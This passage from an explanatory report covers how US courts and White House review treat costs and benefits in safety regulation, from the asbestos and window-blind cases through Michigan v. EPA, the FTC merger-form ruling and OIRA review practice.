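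But the table shows the weakest part of the EPA's case. The agency's totals come to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved for the whole ban. Brakes and similar parts, which are not in the table, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved. Smith called the EPA's work on brakes impressive and wrote that, on the cost figures alone, he would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban.

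The brake ban failed because the EPA had not studied what would replace asbestos. Engineers the agency had commissioned warned that substitutes might not be safe in older cars, whose brakes had been designed for asbestos. If those cars stopped less well, the ban could cause more road deaths than the cancer deaths it prevented. The pipe ban had a similar problem, because the likely replacement was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. Smith did not expect the EPA to test every substitute, but he held that it must consider a substitute's dangers once a challenger produces credible evidence of them. Companies can use this requirement to make writing a rule much more work.

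The court also objected that, in one version of its analysis, the EPA had discounted future costs but not future lives. Smith required the agency to discount both so that they could be compared. He added that it should discount each death from the date of the injury, not the date of exposure. The choice of date matters a great deal for asbestos because the diseases appear long after exposure. At a discount rate of 3%, a death that occurs 30 years after exposure counts for about 41% as much under Smith's method as under the EPA's.

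The EPA had counted costs and benefits only up to 2000. It described lives saved after that as "unquantified benefits" and relied on them to justify the most expensive bans. Smith accepted that such benefits can decide a close case, but he would not let the agency use them as "a trump card". The category is for effects that nobody can measure, and the EPA could have measured these by choosing a longer period. The criticism is sound, but it also weakens Smith's figures on cost per life, which count only the deaths prevented before 2000. Since the EPA had left out later costs as well, the true cost per life saved is unknown.

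The most important fault was that the EPA had not properly examined anything short of a ban. TSCA listed seven types of control, including bans, limits on quantity, warning labels and record-keeping. Smith read the list as requiring the agency to start with the least burdensome type and work out the costs and benefits at each step. The EPA had only compared a complete ban with no further regulation, and its five alternatives were all bans with different dates. The agency had explained that no level of exposure was free of risk, and that other regulators could not protect everyone who handled a product between the factory and the dump. Smith replied that Congress had not asked the agency to eliminate all risk.

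He also wrote that Congress had not demanded an "exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis". That is hard to reconcile with requiring an agency to estimate the costs and benefits of every milder option, across many products, before banning any of those products. The words "least burdensome" support a duty to consider alternatives, but they do not specify how much calculation is needed to reject one.

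The ban survived only for new uses and for products that had already left the US market by July 1989. Rothschild (2024) recounts in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that the EPA then stopped trying to ban chemicals under TSCA, and that people long regarded the law as a dead letter.

### Window cords

The Consumer Product Safety Act also requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to find, before it issues a safety standard, that the standard is the "least burdensome" way to prevent or reduce the risk and that its benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs". The commission must find that the rule, including its starting date, is reasonably necessary, and that any voluntary industry standard is inadequate or that too few firms will follow it. The benefits need not exceed the costs, but the commission needs evidence for every finding, and a manufacturer can challenge each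 one.

The commission made these findings in 2022 for a rule on window blinds. Small children can strangle themselves on the cords, and the commission had counted at least 209 deaths and near-deaths between 2009 and 2021. The industry's voluntary standard already restricted long, accessible cords on ready-made blinds, but not on custom blinds. The commission voted unanimously to extend the restriction to custom blinds and gave companies 180 days to comply. The manufacturers' association sued, and the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule before it took effect.

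In September 2023 the court vacated the rule. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Florence Pan (2023) upheld the commission's reasons for rejecting the voluntary standard, which still allowed some dangerous cords. The commission did not need an experiment to show that a blind without a cord cannot strangle anyone. She also rejected several complaints about the cost-benefit analysis, because an agency often has to guess when the facts are uncertain.

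The serious error was in the prices. To estimate costs, the commission multiplied the expected percentage increase in manufacturing costs by the average price of a blind. It took the prices from a study of two large retailers' online catalogs, which listed almost nothing but ready-made blinds. Custom blinds cost more on average, and some cost $5,000. A 4% increase, for example, would come to $4 for a $100 blind but $12 for a $300 one. The commission argued that its high estimate allowed for this, but it had used the same catalog prices for its high and low estimates, so if the prices were too low, both estimates were too. Pan concluded that the commission lacked the evidence to find a reasonable relationship between benefits and costs, but she did not hold that the costs were too high.

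The commission had also withheld the injury reports behind its estimate of about $23 million in benefits. The association obtained about a third of them, heavily redacted, through freedom-of-information requests. Pan held that the commission should have published the reports during the rulemaking with private details removed. The manufacturers had already questioned the data and could have made a stronger case with the reports. They might have shown, for instance, that many injuries involved a type of shade the industry had since made safer.

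The 180-day deadline failed as well. At least 401 industry commenters had called it unworkable. The commission's own staff recommended one or two years, because old blinds stay in homes for so long that a delay would reduce safety very little. The commission relied on one manufacturer, which had described 180 days as "more than sufficient", and did not explain why it believed that company over everyone else. It also argued that firms had known about the proposal for at least a year. Pan rejected this argument because companies do not have to obey a rule before it is final.

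The commission could fix these errors, and a rule that eliminates dangerous cords may well be justified. But until it adopts a new rule, custom blinds are subject only to the industry's standard, which the commission considered inadequate.

### The chemicals law after 2016

Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from TSCA in 2016. The EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. When choosing the restrictions, the agency must consider, as far as practicable, the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one main alternative. It does not have to start with the mildest control or show that the benefits exceed the costs. The amended law also requires the agency to review chemicals already in use, according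 to *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

In March 2024 the EPA used these powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. Chemical industry associations challenged the ban on using it to make chlorine and other chemicals. The steelworkers' union and several health groups sued because they thought the rule was too weak. According to the blog post *asbestos ban under fire* (2025), the industry's briefs still cited the 1991 decision and its "least burdensome" test. The case went to the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the first ban. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups that sued, recounts that the government's lawyer told the judges at the June 2026 hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical.

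On November 19, 2026, Judge Kurt Engelhardt dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* because nobody had properly established standing. The industry groups had said little more than that the rule affected their members' business, without explaining who those members were or how it hurt them. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes the rule as the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The rule's survival is a practical victory for the EPA, but the new wording remains untested because the court never considered the EPA's reasons.

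Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had considered a similar rule on its merits and vacated it. The rule banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the court rejected the EPA's legal and evidentiary justification. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, notes that the judges vacated the agency's finding of unreasonable risk along with the restrictions. Congress had excluded cost from the stage at which the EPA makes that finding. So a company can still defeat a chemical rule by attacking the evidence of risk, much as employers did in the benzene case.

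In August 2026, while another solvent case was pending, California and other states filed a brief supporting the EPA's rule on trichloroethylene (California Attorney General, 2026). They argued that the chemical itself imposes costs on states and their residents.

### How much the wording decides

The soot and window-cord cases make the best comparison because the D.C. Circuit decided both under essentially the same standard of review. It refused to consider cost in the soot case, even when the EPA asked it to, but in the window-cord case it checked which catalogs the prices came from. The difference comes from the statutes Congress wrote. Under the Clean Air Act, an error in the estimated cost of compliance could not have changed the limit. Under the worker-safety law, such an error would have mattered only if the correct figure showed that the industry could not afford the rule.

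The asbestos case is weaker evidence, because the outcome may have depended partly on the court. TSCA requires "substantial evidence" for a rule, which the Fifth Circuit treats as stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review and the D.C. Circuit treats as the same. A more deferential court might have accepted the EPA's explanation of why labels and workplace controls were not enough. Challengers can file in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they are based, so some can choose the stricter court. But when people sue in several circuits, a judicial panel assigns the case.

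A statute's wording about cost also cannot protect an agency from its other mistakes. The product safety commission would probably have been in trouble for hiding its injury reports even if the law had not mentioned costs. A firm that cannot object to a rule's cost can still challenge the evidence of danger or the procedure. In all these cases, the government had to justify restricting a product or pollutant, whereas a licensing statute can require the company to justify selling its product.

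## Michigan v. EPA and cost as part of a reasonable decision

Many safety and environmental statutes neither require nor forbid agencies to weigh costs. The Clean Water Act, for instance, covers the intakes through which power plants draw cooling water from rivers and lakes. The flow traps fish against screens and sucks in eggs and larvae. The Act requires intakes to reflect the "best technology available" for minimizing this harm, but it does not specify whether a technology can be the "best" if its cost far exceeds the value of the fish it saves.

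In 2004, the EPA wrote a Clean Water Act rule for the cooling water that large existing power plants take in. The most protective option was to recycle the water, but converting the plants would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, roughly nine times as much as the milder rule the agency chose. The agency also let a plant apply for a looser limit if its costs would greatly exceed the benefits. Environmental groups argued that the Act did not allow the EPA to compare costs with benefits, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the "best" technology, which the Act requires, can be the most efficient one, and that Congress had left the EPA free to consider cost by not mentioning it.

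*Entergy* allowed an agency to weigh costs when the statute did not mention them. Six years later, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Court faulted the EPA for refusing to weigh them. Firms could now challenge a rule on cost grounds even if the statute did not mention cost.

### Two stages for power plants

*Michigan* concerned mercury and other hazardous pollutants from coal and oil power plants. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to limit such pollutants across industry. For most industries, the agency decides whether to regulate by looking only at their emissions and the harm those emissions cause. Congress added a step for power plants because a new acid rain program might make them clean enough. The EPA had to study the danger that would remain, and it could regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

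A positive finding starts the second stage. The EPA sorts the plants into groups and sets a minimum standard for each group, equal to the average emissions of the cleanest 12% of plants. It can then set a stricter standard, but the statute requires it to consider cost when doing so.

In a study finished in 1998, the EPA concluded that the acid rain program had not solved the problem and that coal plants might emit up to 30% more hazardous pollution over the next decade. Some children whose mothers had taken in large amounts of mercury had learned to walk and talk late. In 2000 the agency found regulation appropriate, because the emissions were dangerous and the technology to cut them existed, and necessary, because the rest of the Act would not deal with them. It promised to examine costs when it designed the limits. In 2012 it issued the limits, reaffirmed its finding and said that cost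 should not be considered in deciding whether to regulate. Michigan, other states, and groups representing power companies and mines sued.

### The dispute over the first stage

The Court ruled against the EPA in June 2015 by five votes to four. Justice Scalia's majority opinion began with the duty of reasoned decision-making, which requires an agency to consider the relevant factors, normally including a rule's disadvantages. He also reasoned that the word "appropriate" is too broad to leave out something as important as cost. He thought it irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars' worth of benefits.

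Scalia also defined cost to include any disadvantage of a rule. The government had conceded that, on the EPA's reading, a rule could be appropriate even if the equipment it required harmed people's health more than the pollution did. He answered that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". The ban on considering cost in *Whitman* did not help the agency, because Congress had told it to look at public health in that case, whereas "appropriate" does not single out one factor.

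Justice Elena Kagan (2015), writing for the dissenters in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, agreed that the rule would have been unreasonable if the EPA had given cost no thought at all. But in her view the agency had considered cost at every stage except the first. The minimum standards were levels that competing plants had already reached while staying in business. The EPA had divided the plants into several groups to keep the comparisons realistic, with an easier standard for plants on islands, which have little choice of fuel. It let plants average their emissions across the units at one site. It demanded more than the minimum from only one type of plant, which could meet either standard with the same technology. Kagan added that the agency could not have estimated costs at the start, because they depended on limits that it would not write for years.

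Scalia compared the EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price, because he plans to think about it later when choosing the sound system. Kagan thought a better comparison was a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices, knowing she has time to shop around.

Kagan's comparison works only if the driver can still change her mind. Once the EPA had made its finding, the statute required it to set at least the minimum standards. Considering cost later could make the rule cheaper, but the agency could no longer decline to regulate power plants. Kagan pointed out that an executive order also required the EPA to conclude that the benefits justified the costs. But a presidential order cannot release an agency from a duty that Congress imposed, so the majority has the better argument on this point.

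Kagan is more convincing about the practical result, because the Court rejected a rule whose estimated benefits were several times its costs. Scalia would not consider those estimates because the EPA had not relied on them when it made its finding, and a court judges an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, as in the seatbelt case.

### Two ways to count the benefits

Both sides could find support in the EPA's own figures:

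| EPA estimates for the 2012 limits | Per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | $9.6 billion | |
| Benefits of cutting mercury and other hazardous pollutants, where the EPA could value them | $4 million to $6 million | The cost is 1,600 to 2,400 times the benefits |
| All benefits the EPA could value, including those from less soot | $37 billion to $90 billion | The benefits are about 4 to 9 times the cost |

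The totals differ so much because the equipment that captures mercury also reduces soot. The reduction in soot is a co-benefit, a benefit the rule doesn't target. It made up nearly all of the larger total, mainly through 4,200 to 11,000 fewer premature deaths a year.

The small figure is a poor measure of what cutting mercury is worth because it covered only one effect, the IQ points that some children would keep if the freshwater fish their mothers ate were less contaminated. The EPA could not put a value on the other health gains. If the co-benefits are excluded, however, those gains would have to be worth about $9.6 billion a year for the rule to break even, and the agency had no estimate showing that they were.

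Opponents of counting co-benefits argue that Congress gave the EPA a separate program for soot, with its own limits and procedures, and that the agency should not use a mercury rule to get around that program. Supporters answer that preventing a death from soot is just as valuable when a mercury rule does it. They also argue that an agency that counts a rule's harmful side effects should, for consistency, count its helpful ones too. Scalia's definition of cost as any disadvantage strengthens this second argument, because it includes harmful side effects.

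The Court left open whether the EPA could have considered co-benefits because, it said, the agency had not relied on them when it made its finding. The EPA could choose, within reason, how to account for cost, and the Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis with a dollar value for every effect.

In *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, Revesz (2025) nonetheless sees the opinion as a warning that the Court might review the consequences of rules aggressively under other statutes too. Revesz, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Biden, points to the majority's discussion of the rule's benefits, which left out both the co-benefits and the mercury benefits that the EPA could not value.

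### A victory after the money was spent

The Supreme Court returned the case to the D.C. Circuit, which left the limits in force while the EPA considered cost. In 2016 the agency found the cost reasonable and kept the limits. The main compliance deadline had passed two months before the Supreme Court ruled, and most plants had already complied or were close to it, so the ruling saved the industry little money. In 2026 the EPA repealed a later, stricter version of the limits.

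Firms have therefore tried to get rules suspended before they have to spend money complying. In 2016 opponents of the EPA's climate rule for power plants told the Supreme Court what had happened after *Michigan*, and the Court suspended the rule during the litigation. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) arose from a similar request.

The rule in *Ohio* required controls on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, in 23 states whose pollution drifts into other states. Courts then blocked it in 12 of them. Opponents in the remaining 11 argued that the EPA had chosen the controls because they were cost-effective across all 23 states, and had not explained whether they would still be cost-effective if only those 11 were covered. The Court thought this argument would probably succeed and suspended the rule, again by five votes to four.

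Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, pointed to passages suggesting that the EPA had based its calculations on nationwide data, in which case the number of states might not matter. The majority acknowledged some of those passages in a footnote. Revesz thinks the majority dismissed the explanation it had asked for.

In *Ohio*, the EPA had used cost-effectiveness to justify its choice of controls, so the Court required it to explain whether that justification still held if the rule covered fewer states. The challengers did not have to show that the rule cost too much. The SEC had a similar problem in *Business Roundtable*, where it relied on one forecast for costs and another for benefits. When an agency defends a rule on economic grounds, challengers can contest those grounds whether or not the statute mentions cost.

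### How far the duty reaches

On a narrow reading, *Michigan* only interprets one phrase in one section of the Clean Air Act. The opinion partly supports this reading, because Scalia accepted that "appropriate and necessary" might not include cost in other settings. The worker-safety law, for example, defines a safety standard as one that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate", yet in the cotton dust case the Supreme Court did not require OSHA to compare costs with benefits. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit likewise refused to extend *Michigan* to soot limits.

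In Michigan v. EPA, Scalia was explaining what "appropriate" means when he wrote that a rule must not do "significantly" more harm than good. A rule whose measured costs slightly exceed its measured benefits could therefore pass. A broader reading, that every rule must do more good than harm, would help firms a great deal, because any error in a cost estimate could then become a reason to call the rule unlawful. But Scalia declined to require the kind of formal analysis that a court would need to apply that broader test.

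The opinions best support a position between these two. Kagan wrote for four justices that, unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency must take costs into account "in some manner" before it imposes significant burdens. She did not limit this to statutes that use the word "appropriate". The majority's argument that agencies must make reasoned decisions is just as general. All nine justices therefore seem to have accepted that an agency cannot ignore cost when Congress is silent. An agency may be able to meet this duty with only a rough estimate and an explanation of why the rule is worth its cost.

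### Trackers on fishing boats

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has gone further. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), it struck down a federal requirement that charter fishing boats carry GPS trackers so that officials could check whether a boat was at the dock or out on a trip. The equipment cost $3,000 plus monthly fees, a significant expense for small businesses with thin margins. The fisheries statute allows rules that are "necessary and appropriate" for managing fish stocks, and the court held that this phrase requires, at a minimum, that a rule's benefits "reasonably outweigh its costs". The court rejected the tracking requirement because the government already got the same information from cheaper reports.

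The court took from *Michigan* the idea that any disadvantage counts as a cost. But it cited its own 1988 decision, about a worker-safety rule for grain handlers, to support the requirement that benefits outweigh costs. It probably did not need so strict a test, because a rule with almost no benefits would fail any test that considers cost.

### The merger form

A Texas judge applied the same test to a much closer case in 2026. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials look for a threat to competition. If a deal looks suspicious, officials can demand far more information in a "second request". They can also challenge a completed merger, but rarely do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*.

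A 1976 statute requires the FTC to collect the information that is "necessary and appropriate" for this check. In 2024 the commissioners, who came from both parties, voted unanimously to expand the form companies file, which had changed little since 1978. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and two other associations sued. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the new form in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

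The government had estimated that an average filing would take 105 hours instead of 37. At $583 an hour for executives and lawyers, the extra 68 hours would cost $39,644. With 3,515 filings a year, the total would be about $139 million. The Chamber thought the true cost was much higher, but Judge Jeremy Kernodle did not need to decide which figure was right, because he found that the benefits did not justify even the government's estimate.

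The FTC had expected the form to catch more harmful mergers and to save its staff time. Kernodle found that the agency had proven neither benefit. He repeatedly asked its lawyer to name one illegal merger in the previous 46 years that the new form would have prevented, and the lawyer could not. The FTC cited a study of hospital mergers that had later raised prices, but officials had sent second requests in those cases, so the old form had been enough to prompt a closer look. As for staff time, officials investigate only about 8% of reported mergers, while the new form imposed costs on the other 92% as well.

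Kernodle was right about the hospital study, but his demand for a past example is harder to defend, because a merger that nobody investigated leaves little evidence of what a better form would have revealed. The FTC called the demand "insanely lofty". Its *Appellants’ Reply in Support of Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) argued that an agency may write a rule before the harm occurs, and that mergers had changed a great deal since 1978. It also noted that the average extra cost was roughly 0.03% of the value of the smallest deal companies must report.

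The FTC might have done better with a break-even calculation than with its appeals to "experience and expertise". If the new form stopped one merger a year that would have raised prices by 1% in a $14 billion market, customers would save $140 million a year, about as much as all the filings would cost. Kernodle might still have asked why the FTC expected to stop even one such merger. An agency that regulates a rare or new danger will often find that kind of question hard to answer.

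The FTC also argued for the narrow reading of *Michigan*. It said the statutes in *Michigan* and *Mexican Gulf Fishing* had made the agencies decide whether to regulate at all, whereas the merger statute requires a form and leaves the FTC to decide only what goes into it. Kernodle replied that neither case had drawn this distinction.

The agency added that Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis for some other FTC rules and could have done so here. That requirement defeated the click-to-cancel rule, but the statute imposing it bars courts from reviewing the quality of the analysis. Kernodle found a similar requirement in the words "necessary and appropriate" and then examined the quality of the FTC's analysis in detail. He thus enforced an implied requirement more strictly than a court may enforce the express one.

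Challengers can sometimes choose a court that applies the Fifth Circuit's test. Three of the four associations have their headquarters in Washington, but the fourth, the Longview Chamber of Commerce, is in east Texas. It relied on the merger plans of five unnamed members, three of whom had joined after the case began. The FTC complained of forum shopping, saying that none of the associations had a member with standing based in the district. Kernodle held that the Longview Chamber had standing and kept the case.

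The FTC appealed. Baker Botts' *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC's Stay Request* reported that on March 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. Companies therefore went back to the old form. In May the court paused the appeal until December 31 at the government's request, to give officials time to propose a replacement. Gibson Dunn expects the proposal to build on the 2024 form (*Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*, 2026). The FTC has said it may write a new rule however the litigation ends. If it does, the Fifth Circuit may never decide whether Kernodle was right.

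### Who decides what "appropriate" means

When the Court decided *Entergy* and *Michigan*, judges still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The majority and the dissent in *Michigan* disagreed about whether the EPA's reading was reasonable, according to Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015). The Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Judges may still find an agency's view on whether a phrase includes cost persuasive, but they no longer have to defer to it.

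The change does not always favor firms. Under *Chevron*, one administration could read an unclear statute as allowing it to weigh costs, and the next could read it as forbidding this. Now, once a court has settled the meaning, both must follow it. A firm that persuades a court that a statute requires attention to cost gains a requirement that later administrations cannot drop. But an agency cannot use cost to justify a weaker rule if a court finds that the statute excludes it, as in the EPA's soot case.

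*Loper Bright* also contains a passage that helps agencies. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion and cited *Michigan* for the point that words such as "appropriate" can grant it. The FTC relied on this passage in the merger case. If the FTC is right, a court should identify the outer limits of the agency's discretion and then ask only whether the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

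Kernodle did not discuss the passage. He ruled that the FTC had exceeded its legal authority because it had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs, and he found the rule arbitrary for largely the same reason. The FTC had argued that the associations' claim about its authority was really a complaint about its reasoning. The distinction matters because judges are supposed to defer to an agency only on its reasoning. If other courts follow Kernodle, a firm could avoid much of that deference by arguing that the statute authorizes only rules whose benefits outweigh their costs.

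## White House review of costs and benefits

In the cases so far, firms sued after an agency had finished its rule. But the White House usually reviews a costly rule before then, and can delay, weaken or stop it. In 2011 the EPA wanted to tighten the national limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 parts per billion to 70. It estimated that this would cost $19 billion to $25 billion a year by 2020 and bring benefits of $13 billion to $37 billion. Under *Whitman*, the EPA could not consider that cost. President Obama nonetheless asked it to withdraw the rule, mentioning the burden on a recovering economy, and Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA, sent the draft back. The EPA did not adopt a limit of 70 until 2015.

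### Four presidential orders

Presidents created White House review of costs and benefits by executive order. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291, of February 1981, required agencies to write a regulatory impact analysis for every major rule. Where the law allowed, the order barred agencies from acting unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which Congress had just set up to control government paperwork, checked the analyses.

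President Clinton replaced Reagan's system in 1993 with Order 12866, which is still the main one. According to Orrick's *Executive Order on Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2025), the order limited OIRA's review to "significant" rules. The current text, the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), covers rules that may affect the economy by at least $100 million a year and smaller ones that raise new legal or policy issues. Clinton also softened the test by requiring agencies to make a "reasoned determination" that benefits "justify" costs, which leaves room for benefits that can't be given a dollar value.

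Both presidents exempted from review the independent agencies, which Congress had tried to shield from White House control. OIRA therefore did not review the SEC's shareholder-voting rule, the FTC's click-to-cancel rule or the product safety commission's window-cord rule. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. These agencies must now send OIRA their significant rules before publication, though the Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt.

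Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Under the order, an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits this, and must offset the new rule's costs. The order limits costs regardless of benefits, while the earlier orders required agencies to compare the two.

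### Which guidance is in force

Agencies write their analyses according to Circular A-4, a guidance document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA. The 2003 version is in force. Trump ordered its return in Order 14192, and Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, confirms that the government rescinded the 2023 version.

Besides using a lower discount rate, the 2023 version recommended looking at effects worldwide and allowed analysts to give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes. The 2003 version concentrates on effects within the United States. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, agencies must again calculate results at both 3% and 7%. The hypothetical cancer rule in the first section, which passed at 2%, fails at both rates.

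### How a review works

An agency gives OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks the significant ones. OIRA then has ten working days to mark any others it considers significant. For each significant rule, the agency submits the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule may have large economic effects, the agency must also provide the underlying analysis, with numbers where feasible, and compare the rule with realistic alternatives. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and White House offices for comment.

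OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft rule, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same information. OMB's director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The head of the agency proposing the rule can also ask for more time, and the order sets no limit on these extensions, so in practice a review can last as long as the White House wants if the agency's head is willing to ask. In February 2011 OSHA submitted a proposal to limit silica dust, which scars workers' lungs and causes cancer, and OIRA kept the draft for two and a half years. OSHA expected the rule eventually to prevent nearly 700 deaths a year.

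That was an extreme case, but delays were common at the time. A 2013 study by Curtis Copeland for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, found that reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Officials at rulemaking agencies told Copeland that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the 2012 election.

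During the review, companies and other outsiders can ask for a meeting. OIRA must invite the agency to attend and record the date, the participants and the subject. The public can follow a rule's review online. For example, a page of OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* shows that a proposal on fees for foreign students' work permits reached OIRA on August 20, 2026. The page has a link for requesting a meeting but does not include the draft. If a rule has not yet been proposed, outsiders may have to argue about a text they have not seen, which gives an advantage to firms that follow the agency closely.

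The agency then revises the draft in response to comments from OIRA and other departments. If disagreements remain, OIRA can return the rule with a written explanation that cites the relevant part of the order. The agency's head can take the dispute to the President, but companies and safety groups cannot. The agency generally may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes its review or runs out of time.

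Formal returns are uncommon. John Graham, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, returned more than 20 rules within about a year of taking office in 2001, but later heads did so much less often. Counts of returns understate OIRA's influence, because an agency that expects a return can withdraw the rule first. The order requires OIRA to explain returns but does not require agencies to explain withdrawals, so a high rate of withdrawals could mean that OIRA blocks many rules or that agencies often change their minds.

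After an agency publishes a rule, it must identify the changes that OIRA suggested, and OIRA must release the documents the two exchanged. Those documents also become public if the agency announces that it has dropped the rule, but the public cannot see them as long as the draft stays under review.

### Who supplies the cost estimates

The agency's economists write the analysis, often with help from contractors. Much of the information they need, such as the price of new equipment or the hours a form takes to complete, comes from the companies that will have to follow the rule. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs OIRA's approval to ask the same questions of ten or more people or companies. It may therefore rely on public prices, as the product safety commission did with window blinds, or on figures that trade associations send in.

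Firms can give the agency cost estimates before it writes a proposal and in comments on the published version, and they can bring a consultant's study to a meeting at OIRA. They have a reason to choose high estimates, though they may also know their costs better than anyone else. The people a rule protects seldom have comparable data about its benefits, and some of them, such as workers who will develop lung disease in twenty years, do not yet know they will be harmed.

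OIRA's economists can question whether a cost estimate is too high or too low, and they can ask the agency to analyze a cheaper alternative. If the agency adopts that alternative, a firm saves money without going to court.

### A disclaimer and a way around it

Nobody can enforce Order 12866 in court, because it is intended only to improve the government's "internal management". Orders 14192 and 12291 contain similar language.

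But the same section of Order 12866 does not affect any "otherwise available judicial review," so a challenger can still use a flaw in the impact analysis to argue that the agency breached its duty to make a reasoned decision.

After the EPA extended its rules on safe renovation of houses with lead paint to more homes, builders challenged its cost-benefit analysis in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012). The D.C. Circuit held that when an agency relies on such an analysis, a serious flaw in it can make the rule unreasonable, but the builders lost because they had not shown one. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, note that courts have often examined impact analyses that no statute required, although a few judges have questioned whether courts may do so.

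An agency can reduce the danger by not relying on its analysis, but then the analysis does little to justify the rule. A careful analysis may also help the agency in court, as the lawsuit data in the next section suggest.

The people a rule would protect have a harder time suing when OIRA delays it, because there is no final rule to challenge. Their best argument is usually that the delay violates a statutory deadline, but many safety statutes don't set one. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal judge held that OIRA could not use its review to delay a rule on hazardous-waste tanks past the deadline Congress had set.

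### Who attends the meetings

Rena Steinzor and colleagues studied OIRA's meeting records in *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011), a report for the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation. They counted 1,080 meetings between October 2001 and June 2011, with 5,759 appearances by outside participants. Regulated industries accounted for 65% of these appearances and public interest groups for about 12%. OIRA changed 84% of the EPA's rules, compared with 65% of other agencies' rules.

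The attendance figures are good evidence that firms use the meetings far more than safety groups do, but weaker evidence of influence. OIRA says it meets anyone who asks, so firms may ask more often. The rules that attract the most meetings are also likely to be the most expensive and disputed, and OIRA might have changed those even without the meetings. A "change" in the records may be anything from a corrected sentence to a weaker limit.

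Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined influence more directly in *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015). Using a statistical model of more than 1,500 reviewed rules, they found that rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied OIRA about them. They found the same when only business groups lobbied, but not for public interest groups. This is better evidence than attendance alone, but it does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, because businesses may choose to lobby on rules that OIRA already dislikes.

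In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 85 health, safety and environmental rules that had been changed, returned or withdrawn after reaching OIRA. It concluded that OIRA had significantly affected about a third of them. Most reviews that lead to a change therefore seem to leave the substance of the rule alone.

### Whether the analysis changes decisions

Economists have found that analysis made some rules cheaper or more effective. But in their survey of the research, Carrigan and colleagues report that many studies found it had little influence overall. Agencies sometimes decide first and write the analysis afterwards to satisfy OIRA or to prepare for a lawsuit.

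The researchers studied 126 expensive rules that agencies had proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later adopted. Trained evaluators had scored each impact analysis from 0 to 20, and the average was 10.7. Agencies explained how they had used the analysis in their decision for only 53 of the rules, or 42%. The share of analyses that agencies used could be higher, because an agency might use an analysis without describing how. The study would also miss any proposal that an agency abandoned because of a poor result.

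When Congress relaxed the product safety commission's duty to compare costs with benefits, the commission stopped doing the analysis because it expected to write rules faster that way. This suggests that the commission did not think the analysis was worth the delay.

### Does review favor industry?

Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz argued in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (2006) that White House review is biased against regulation. Revesz later ran the office that conducts it, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Supporters of review often assume that agencies regulate too much because officials want bigger budgets or care only about their own mission. Bagley and Revesz answered that an agency can just as easily regulate too little, for instance because the industry it supervises has won it over. OIRA mostly reviews rules that agencies want to issue,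 so it can make an excessive rule milder but rarely considers rules that a timid agency never wrote. Delay also favors less regulation, because firms save money and people stay exposed to the hazard while a safety rule is held up.

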